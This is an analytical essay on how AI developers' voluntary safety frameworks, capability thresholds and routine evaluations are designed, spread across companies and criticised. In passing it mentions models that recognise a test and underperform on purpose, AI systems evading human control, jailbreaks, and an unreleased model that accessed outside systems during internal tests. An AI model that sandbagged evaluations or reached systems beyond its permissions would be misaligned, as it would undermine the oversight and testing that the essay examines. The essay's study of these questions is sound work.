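# How voluntary AI safety frameworks and their routine evaluations are adopted and challenged

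## What is a voluntary AI safety framework, and what does it require developers to test?

A voluntary AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to what it finds. The leading developers focus on a few dangers: help with chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that evade human control or speed up AI research. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research organisation METR, listed twelve such documents around the end of 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

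Developers test their models with evaluations, which measure what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well a safeguard holds. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, limiting who gets access, or securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Capability thresholds link evaluations to safeguards. Each threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. A framework is therefore roughly a conditional promise that if a model reaches a threshold, the developer will strengthen its safeguards.

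Developers report the results mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card is released with a model and includes its evaluation results. A risk report is a periodic written argument about the total risk from a developer's models, which outsiders may review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) in eight numbered claims, several hedged with phrases like "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". It also includes a section on the argument's limitations and Claude's review of the whole assessment.

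### What "voluntary" means

Anthropic calls its policy "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The company writes the rules, and one of its staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the judgement calls on how to interpret them. That officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose part of the board. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Google has updated its framework less often, with four editions in 23 months according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

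Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished a round three days late. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the next version extended the interval to six months because the shorter one produced rushed work. Extending the interval may well have been right, but Anthropic made that decision itself after missing a deadline.

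Anthropic places some constraints on itself. It publicly logs each change to its framework, lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and commissions an outside review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Governments have also begun to require documents of this kind, so the word "voluntary" is less accurate than it was. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate compliance documents. A developer may therefore be legally required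 to describe its process but still largely choose its own thresholds and tests.

### From a feared harm to a decision

Developers first have to write a threat description that specifies who would do the harm, what the model would contribute, and how bad the result would be, because a claim like "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets its threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

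At this stage, companies must judge what to include, and they do not always agree. OpenAI puts biological evaluations ahead of nuclear ones, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also thinks monitoring after release may deal with harmful manipulation (the use of models to distort people's beliefs and behaviour) better than testing beforehand. Google made the opposite choice on manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon — Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than ten pages on manipulation tests for that model.

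Developers next choose a substitute task that they can score safely, such as answering hard laboratory questions or planning part of a procedure, because they cannot let someone try to start an epidemic with a model's help. OpenAI describes its evaluations before deployment as measuring "proxies", and somebody has to judge how closely each proxy matches the real activity. The gap is narrower for AI research, which developers can observe in their own offices. Google reasons that outside groups are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside the tests.

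Whoever runs the test has to decide how hard to try to draw out the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step, although it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. A model might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has a separate heading for this possibility.

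To interpret test scores, developers have to decide which ones are worrying. They also need a margin, because models improve between one round of tests and the next. Google sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold, but it dropped the number in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one.

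Even with a cut-off, a test score does not settle whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. Its staff therefore also use expert probing and outside evaluations to reach what the company calls a "holistic judgment". They have sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because they could not rule it out. The judgment can also change with new evidence. OpenAI first thought that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and after further evaluations it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did. Google grants that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

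Finally, the developer chooses safeguards, estimates the residual risk (the risk that remains with those safeguards in place), and decides whether that risk is acceptable and whether to release the model. One contentious consideration is how the model compares with those already public. Google may count it in favour of a release that other public models are just as capable and have few protections, since its own model then adds little danger. Anthropic allows itself a similar argument, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, and the company must set out how its models compare with its competitors'.

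### A worked example: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading programmes do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

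In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. By using that word, the company commits to safeguards without claiming to have proved that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help.

Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 falls below the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly older model that it had already placed below the threshold. It ran a portfolio of evaluations and found that the two models' results differed only modestly. Mythos 5.1 had weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts, which is the ability that CB-2 describes.

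So the finding depends on at least two expert judgements: that weaknesses of this kind disqualify a model, and that the modest differences elsewhere do not matter. Anthropic's summary of the finding cites no deciding score. This is a legitimate way to reason, and may be better than trusting a single number, but it means that an error about Mythos 5.1 would probably carry over to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organisations, METR and a firm called Frontier Design, among those that evaluated the model before release. In the system card's summary, though, Anthropic cites external testing to support its conclusion about AI research but not its conclusion about weapons.

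Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the "expanded biological safeguards" it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For CB-1, the company's policy provides for classifiers (software that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, and continual attempts to find jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's restrictions. For CB-2, it plans protection at least as strong over a wider range of uses. Anthropic may have already partly implemented the CB-2 plan for a model it places below CB-2, though this is an inference from the word "expanded".

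### How the three companies arrange the steps

The companies follow a similar sequence but set their thresholds differently. Anthropic and OpenAI separate known weapons from new ones. Google uses the scale of harm, with a critical level for severe harm and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. CB-1 and CB-2 therefore have no exact counterparts at Google.

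The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google, as Rijo reports, compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Two companies could therefore get the same results from the same model and still disagree about how much it helps.

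The companies also differ in how much they fix in advance. OpenAI sets performance levels that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine this, and commits to making a reasoned argument instead. This lets its staff replace outdated tests, but leaves outsiders with less to hold them to.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
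|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons | Help for people with basic training to use known weapons; a substitute for rare experts on new ones | Tier 2: novices create known threats. Tier 3: experts develop new ones, or the model completes the whole process without human intervention | Tracked level: significant harm. Critical level: severe harm |
| Margin for error | No fixed margin | Safety margins; may assume a crossing that it cannot rule out | Alert thresholds for critical levels |
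| Written case | System cards and risk reports | Justification for accepting the remaining risk | Safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) for models at a critical level |

Each company makes the final decision internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards before it advises on deployment. At Google, internal governance bodies decide whether to accept the risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework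 still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same objection applies, to a degree, to Anthropic and OpenAI.

All three developers are still revising their frameworks. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's version 3.1 dates from April, and Rijo found it was still the newest in late September. OpenAI's framework is the least settled. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and again before public release, whereas the process had previously run only once, just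 before release.

### Three questions about any check

A check can "work" in three senses, and each needs its own evidence. It is reliable if two competent teams testing the same model would get the same result. It is predictive if the models that score higher actually lead to more harm. It is beneficial if acting on the result leaves people better off than if nobody had run the check.

Suppose a blood test detects a certain cancer at age 62, three years before symptoms would have revealed it. The test is reliable, with laboratories getting the same reading every time, and people with high readings do go on to fall ill. But suppose also that early treatment does nothing to slow this cancer, so the patient dies at 68 either way. The test would then make people patients for three more years, and expose them to any harm from the treatment, without helping them live longer. Survival after diagnosis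 would still rise from three years to six, but only because the diagnosis came earlier. To discover that the test was useless, doctors would have to compare deaths among people who were offered it with deaths among similar people who were not.

The reliability of AI evaluations depends heavily on elicitation, since a team that tries harder to draw out a model's abilities will tend to get a higher score from the same model. It is more difficult to establish whether the scores predict real-world harm. For biological weapons, there is fortunately no series of AI-assisted attacks to check the scores against.

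The benefit of a developer's tests also depends on what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to put safeguards in place while less careful rivals carried on, the world could end up less safe. Google makes the milder claim that its mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. If they are right, a developer could measure a danger accurately, follow its framework exactly, and still prevent very little harm.

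## How did safety frameworks spread from one company to many?

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that rivals would copy the policy. It wrote that wide adoption could create a "race to the top", because each company would have to solve certain safety problems before it could build a more powerful model. The first version took effect on 19 September. Anthropic modelled the policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms.

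Anthropic credited an outside group, METR (then called ARC Evals), with originating the approach. A week later METR published its own general version, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It proposed that a good policy should specify the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, and the tests that would give early warning. The developer should also say whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments. METR expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outside groups would then compare and criticise the policies. Governments writing binding rules could later draw on this experience and hire the people who had gained it.

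Safety frameworks were easy to agree to because under them a company slows down only if tests reveal a dangerous ability. People who expect catastrophe and people who find the worry premature can both support that. METR made this argument, and *The current state of RSPs*, an essay from about a year later, repeats it. But the agreement depends on both groups trusting the tests, and METR said the evaluations had to be accurate enough.

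In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) gives answers that the company first sent in a letter of 5 October. By the end of that month, just before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, seven companies had responded, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023): Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) makes clear that the government's own list of suggested practices was not binding. Still, officials had asked all seven companies about capability scaling when Anthropic's policy was the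 main published example.

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. So three companies had frameworks before any of them made an international promise to write one.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates alongside the large American developers. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to do so before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

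*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, committed each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it had chosen them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

The companies still kept a lot of freedom. They could define a threshold by a model's abilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards, or the setting in which people would use it. They could withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosing it was out of proportion to the public benefit. They promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their risks, so a company could keep that promise by saying that no outsiders took part.

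Four more companies signed later. The table compares the signatories with the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as it stood in December 2025.

| By December 2025 | Signed at Seoul | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung | |
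| Had not published a framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

In August 2024, the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three frameworks and mentioned Magic's policy in a footnote. The March 2025 edition covered twelve frameworks, and the December 2025 edition covered the same twelve. Naver had published its framework in the summer of 2024, although the first edition did not mention it. The remaining seven companies published theirs around the French summit. The deadline seems to have mattered a great deal to the companies that were willing to comply, but it did not get the others to publish, and the commitments included no penalty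 for missing it.

### What the twelve documents have in common

METR checked each framework for nine elements:

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards at deployment | 11 | 12 | |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
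| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 | |

Every company plans to update its framework, but a third give no conditions for halting development. The least common element is eliciting a model's full capabilities during evaluation, without which a low score means little.

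METR recorded only whether each framework contained an element, so a vague sentence may count the same as a detailed procedure. It also took its list of elements from what the first three frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had in common. The table therefore shows how closely later frameworks resemble those three, and would not include a good idea that appeared only in a later one.

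The companies differ more in the dangers they cover. Most include biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta and G42 (an Abu Dhabi company) leave out automated research. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

Companies also disagree about how far to rely on numbers. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a numerical score. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds, arguing that they allow flexibility while the field is still learning how to assess these risks. xAI's approach is easier for outsiders to check, since anyone with access to the model can rerun a benchmark. But a benchmark measures risk only indirectly, and a company that has published a numerical limit may find it awkward to act on doubts about what a score means.

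### What kind of standard is a safety framework?

Sociologists have studied how voluntary rules spread in many other industries. The main survey, Timmermans and Epstein's *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (2010), defines standardisation as building uniformity across time and place through agreed rules. It draws on Brunsson and Jacobsson's *A World of Standards* (2000), which treats standards as a form of regulation in their own right. Standards can coordinate behaviour when states or organisations are too weak to give orders, and compliance is usually more voluntary than with other kinds of regulation. This describes Seoul well, because in 2024 no single government could have ordered American, Chinese, French and Emirati companies to test their models in the same way.

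Brunsson and Jacobsson observed that standards can move authority from experts to rules. AI safety frameworks have done this only partly, because a company's own staff still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The problem that AI companies needed to coordinate on was competition. Grillo, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization*, define standardization as recording a limited set of solutions to coordination problems, which people then expect many parties to use repeatedly. Railways, for example, need a common gauge because trains cross from one company's track to another's. AI models do not have to fit together, but caution puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals are cautious too. METR addressed this problem in 2023 by suggesting an exception for a developer that found its rivals' risks unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them.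 The developer could continue scaling, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

Timmermans and Epstein distinguish four types of standard. Design standards specify the properties of a product. Terminological standards define the meaning of words, as the International Classification of Diseases does. Performance standards set an outcome, such as the highest acceptable rate of complications from an operation. Procedural standards specify the steps to take when certain conditions arise.

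A safety framework is mainly a procedural standard. Its capability thresholds look like performance standards, but crossing one is a trigger for the developer's next step rather than a failure by the model. xAI's numerical benchmarks are closer to a performance standard. Words like "High" and "Critical" could become terminological standards if companies used them in the same way, but so far they do not.

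A company's framework is a rule it has written for itself. The Seoul text is the standard that many companies share, and it calls on each of them to write a procedure. This probably helped the standard spread, because sixteen companies could sign without agreeing on any test or score, but it also makes adoption weak evidence of safety.

Timmermans and Epstein's history suggests other reasons for the speed. The electrical industry, with relatively few competitors, standardised quickly, while the fragmented chemical industry did so only after companies merged. Frontier AI also has relatively few competitors. They also note that a standard may reflect a lowest common denominator, the power of the strongest party, a negotiated compromise, or what most parties already do. The Seoul commitments look like a mixture of these. Three of the most prominent signatories already had frameworks, so the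 commitments required little of them, and the wording was loose enough for the rest to accept.

### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. The first is coercion, sometimes informal, by governments and others on whom an organisation depends. The second is imitation of organisations that seem successful or legitimate, which is common under uncertainty. The third is professional norms, which spread through shared training, networks and hiring. DiMaggio and Powell argued that all three can spread a practice without any evidence that it makes organisations more effective. If they are right, the adoption of frameworks by twelve companies is weak evidence that frameworks work.

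Informal coercion best explains the timing. The British government asked for safety policies in 2023, two governments secured a promise with a deadline in 2024, and a burst of publication followed. But the pressure was weak. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access. Britain had let that promise go unmet for six months, so it was not in a strong position to enforce another. California and the European Union later made frameworks a legal requirement.

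The evidence that companies imitated one another's frameworks is their similar wording, which METR's comparisons quote. OpenAI's original framework graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft later used the same four words. Microsoft also defined medium risk almost exactly as OpenAI had, as a model helping existing experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", while Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training, and G42 later wrote of a person with "only introductory biology experience". These companies may all test for biological weapons risks because the weapons are dangerous, but that doesn't explain the similar phrasing.

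Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it may have learned the scheme directly from OpenAI. Even without such a link, companies had reason to copy each other. A reviewer of *ARC Evals*, the forum post that presented METR's proposal, concluded that nobody knew how to write a policy that was predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak. A company facing that problem and a deadline would naturally start from a document a respected competitor had already published. Anthropic encouraged this, writing in its October 2024 policy that risk governance should be "exportable".

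A fairly small group of specialists also carried the idea between organisations. METR credits much of the idea's content to Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR with the framing and language, later joined Anthropic. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. METR also offers help to developers considering a framework and has written example drafts for them. These few careers do not show how common such moves are, but these people were involved early, when their influence would have been greatest.

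Individual specialists may also explain some of the differences between frameworks. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser at the time of the Seoul summit, leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that helped create a well-known benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons. His influence may be part of the reason xAI relies so much on benchmarks.

The Frontier Model Forum gives the largest developers a more formal way to share practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its series of reports on implementing frameworks covers thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and outside assessment. The reports describe a typical process in which a developer assesses a model's capabilities and then, if needed, the safeguards. The Forum says that it is describing what its members do or are considering, and that no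 prescribed standards exist yet. But a company writing its first framework could easily treat these descriptions as instructions.

METR's table is a rough test of the Forum's influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine elements, but that was almost guaranteed because METR derived the list from their frameworks. The Forum's other three members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have 26 of a possible 27. The six companies outside the founding and 2024 membership have 36 of a possible 54, and only one of them, G42, covers elicitation. This fits the idea that shared professional norms produce similar documents. But the Forum's members are rich companies with large safety teams, and they might have written thorough frameworks anyway. G42 has all nine elements, so a company doesn't need to be a member to cover them all.

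### Could similar risks or regulation explain it instead?

A simpler explanation is that similar products create similar dangers. If several companies build models that can answer expert questions in biology, competent teams at each company ought to check whether the models could help someone make a weapon, even if no other company does. Cohere's framework supports this view, since Cohere has a different business and chose to focus on different risks.

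Similar risks explain other cases less well. Magic builds coding models, yet its policy lists biological weapons as a potential concern. Between the March and December 2025 editions of METR's comparison, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of covered dangers, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. If the risks alone determined what a framework covered, two companies with comparable models should not have moved in opposite directions in the same year. Similar risks also cannot explain why seven companies published around the same summit. They probably explain much of the common interest in biology and cyberattacks, while the deadline explains the timing and borrowing explains a good part of the language.

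Companies may also have adopted frameworks to shape future laws, by making their own practices the obvious model, or to prevent them, by persuading governments that laws were unnecessary. Timmermans and Epstein describe a precedent in forestry. After the World Wildlife Fund helped set up a certification scheme, the forest industry objected to how it worked and created its own competing schemes.

Some supporters of voluntary frameworks openly wanted to shape regulation. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its policy would be useful to policymakers, and METR saw company policies as a trial run for regulation. In the UK government's Seoul announcement, Hendrycks said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and IBM's Christina Montgomery supported "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability".

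The evidence that companies wanted to forestall laws is weaker. In October 2023, METR revised its proposal because some readers worried that it presented company policies as a good substitute for regulation. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". We would expect such a reply if voluntary promises had eased the pressure for a law, but it was one reply from a press office and is not evidence of what the companies intended.

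Lobbying records could help distinguish the two motives. A company that opposes a bill by citing its own framework is probably trying to forestall regulation, while one that supports a bill resembling its framework is trying to shape it. The same company could do both on different bills. Internal drafts and emails would be better evidence, particularly if they showed which competitor's document the writers consulted or which official they were trying to satisfy.

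To find out how much the risks themselves explain the choice of tests, researchers could look at developers that have comparable models but never signed the commitments. If those developers run much the same tests, outside pressure matters less than it seems. A cleaner approach would be an experiment in which several teams of security and biology experts receive a description of a model and the harms to prevent, then design their own tests without seeing any existing framework. If most teams designed roughly the tests that companies now run, similar risks would be enough to explain the choice. It would be hard to find enough qualified people who had not already worked with METR or one of the developers.

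## How does a particular evaluation become routine?

Most frameworks name the dangers that a developer will test for and let its staff choose the tests. They usually run a test that some team has already built for its own purpose, and they publish the score in a system card. The developer repeats the test in its next card so that readers can compare the two models. After a few rounds, outsiders expect the score and complain if it is missing. A framework, an official guideline or an industry report may eventually name the test, and after that a developer has to justify leaving it out.

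People ask for evidence at some of these steps but not at others. Whoever builds a test normally checks that its answers are right and measures how well human experts do, because a score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. The first developer to use the test for safety has to explain how it relates to the danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, required "strong evidence" that a model lacked the skills in question, along with a check that the results reflected the model's abilities rather than a fault in the test. Anthropic's own executives judged whether the evidence was good enough.

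The main reason for a developer to repeat a test is that the previous model's card included it. Omitting the score can then look worse than publishing an uninformative one. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep "scorecards" for its models. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024 without publishing one, a critic treated the omission as an unmet commitment. The criticism was fair because OpenAI had made the promise, but it was about whether the company had published its scores, not how informative they were.

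SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, was an early reader of OpenAI's framework. In *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, it asked the company to explain what makes an evaluation correlate well with risk. Another early reader, Zvi Mowshowitz, warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that a company could treat safety requirements as boxes to tick, which would destroy their value.

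### Anthropic's testing interval

Anthropic wrote its testing interval into the first version of its policy, a step that usually comes last. In September 2023, the company promised to test for the next level of danger each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in training methods, so it rises with better methods as well as with more chips. The three-month rule was for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) and better software tools.

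The fourfold testing interval followed from the safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would raise the alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the alarm should go off at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and its next test would come at 396, still well short of 600. With a sevenfold interval, the next test would come at 693, which is too late. The interval therefore had to be smaller than the buffer, but this does not explain why the buffer should be sixfold rather than threefold or tenfold. Anthropic also suggested it might test at every doubling once models became more dangerous.

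OpenAI (2023) chose the shorter interval in its first framework, published on 18 December, and promised tests at every doubling of effective compute. Over a sixteenfold increase, that means four tests, compared with two at a fourfold interval. SaferAI preferred OpenAI's figure. It pointed out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so some other ability might change the risk over a threefold increase or less. This is an observation of how quickly models change, but it covers only one ability and so is weak support for a general rule.

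SaferAI gave no similar evidence about time, but it suggested that OpenAI could draw on Anthropic's commitment to test every three months. One company's choice can start to become an industry norm in this way, even while that company struggles to keep to the schedule.

When Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, it disclosed in its policy updates that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It kept the fourfold interval, even though the calculation behind the interval had relied on the buffer. Anthropic may have had other grounds for keeping it. But in its May 2025 policy, the company still called the measurement of effective compute an open research question, so the interval was a precise multiple of a quantity it did not yet know how to measure well.

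Anthropic doubled the time limit in the same revision to avoid rushed testing. That is a good reason for a longer interval, but it concerns staff workload rather than how much more dangerous a model can become in six months. Anthropic said it measured the interval in months because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and better prompting.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside commentary on the revision, called the new schedule weaker than the old one. It objected partly to the word "routinely", arguing that Anthropic had committed to routinely check whether six months had passed or a fourfold increase had occurred, but not to carry out a full assessment at least every six months. In the discussion below the commentary, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team disputed this reading. They conceded that staff had significantly under-elicited the models in earlier tests,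 but said the models were too far from the thresholds for this to matter much. The concession somewhat supports the company's claim that its three-month rounds had been rushed.

| Policy version | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Reason for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold increase | Three months | Fourfold is less than the sixfold buffer; the time limit catches later improvements |
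| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Fourfold increase | Six months of accumulated improvements | Three months crowded out better testing |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | None | A risk report every three to six months | None given for the range |

By 2025, compute was also becoming a less useful trigger for evaluations. OpenAI noted that it could improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and turned to evaluations it could run more frequently. A rule that requires evaluation only after a fourfold increase in training compute would miss some of those improvements.

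In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy replaced the testing interval with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic's announcement did not explain this range. The two earlier testing intervals were also three and six months. This may be a coincidence, but it looks as if the company reused familiar numbers for a new task.

In addition to its scheduled analyses, Anthropic has to publish one under version 3.4 when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public. It also has 30 days to publish one after finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules respond to what a model can do, which the compute trigger was meant to approximate, but the company decides what counts as "significantly".

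### Biology questions and laboratory protocols

Biology tests followed the usual path more closely. In 2024 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, published LAB-Bench, more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions meant to measure how useful models are for biology research. For one part, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse introduced mistakes into published laboratory procedures, and the model has to work out how to fix the experiment. Rising scores were good news for FutureHouse, because a model that can fix a failed experiment is a better research assistant.

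Safety teams read the same rise as a warning, because somebody making a biological weapon would also have to fix failed experiments. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which reports Preparedness Framework evaluations for an early reasoning model, used 108 ProtocolQA questions. OpenAI rewrote them from multiple-choice to short-answer questions and had 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience answer them, to compare the model with experts.

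OpenAI repeated the test less than three months later in its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, and again for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic also used LAB-Bench questions, including ProtocolQA, in its card for Claude Opus 4. Within about a year, two competing companies had made a benchmark for research assistants part of their safety testing.

The 19 scientists' answers let readers compare a model with people who do this work. Other evidence is needed to show whether a model that beats the scientists would help an amateur at a laboratory bench. But once OpenAI had collected the answers, it could reuse them for every later model at almost no cost.

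Anthropic originally proposed a narrower use for quick tests. In its first policy, it suggested running a simple multiple-choice test for certain risks and skipping the more thorough evaluation unless the model did well. This is sensible because a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to guide someone through a difficult procedure.

By February 2026 this screening had largely stopped working in biology, because Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use these tests to make a strong case that the risk was low, although passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. A developer can keep publishing the scores for comparison after they stop being useful for decisions.

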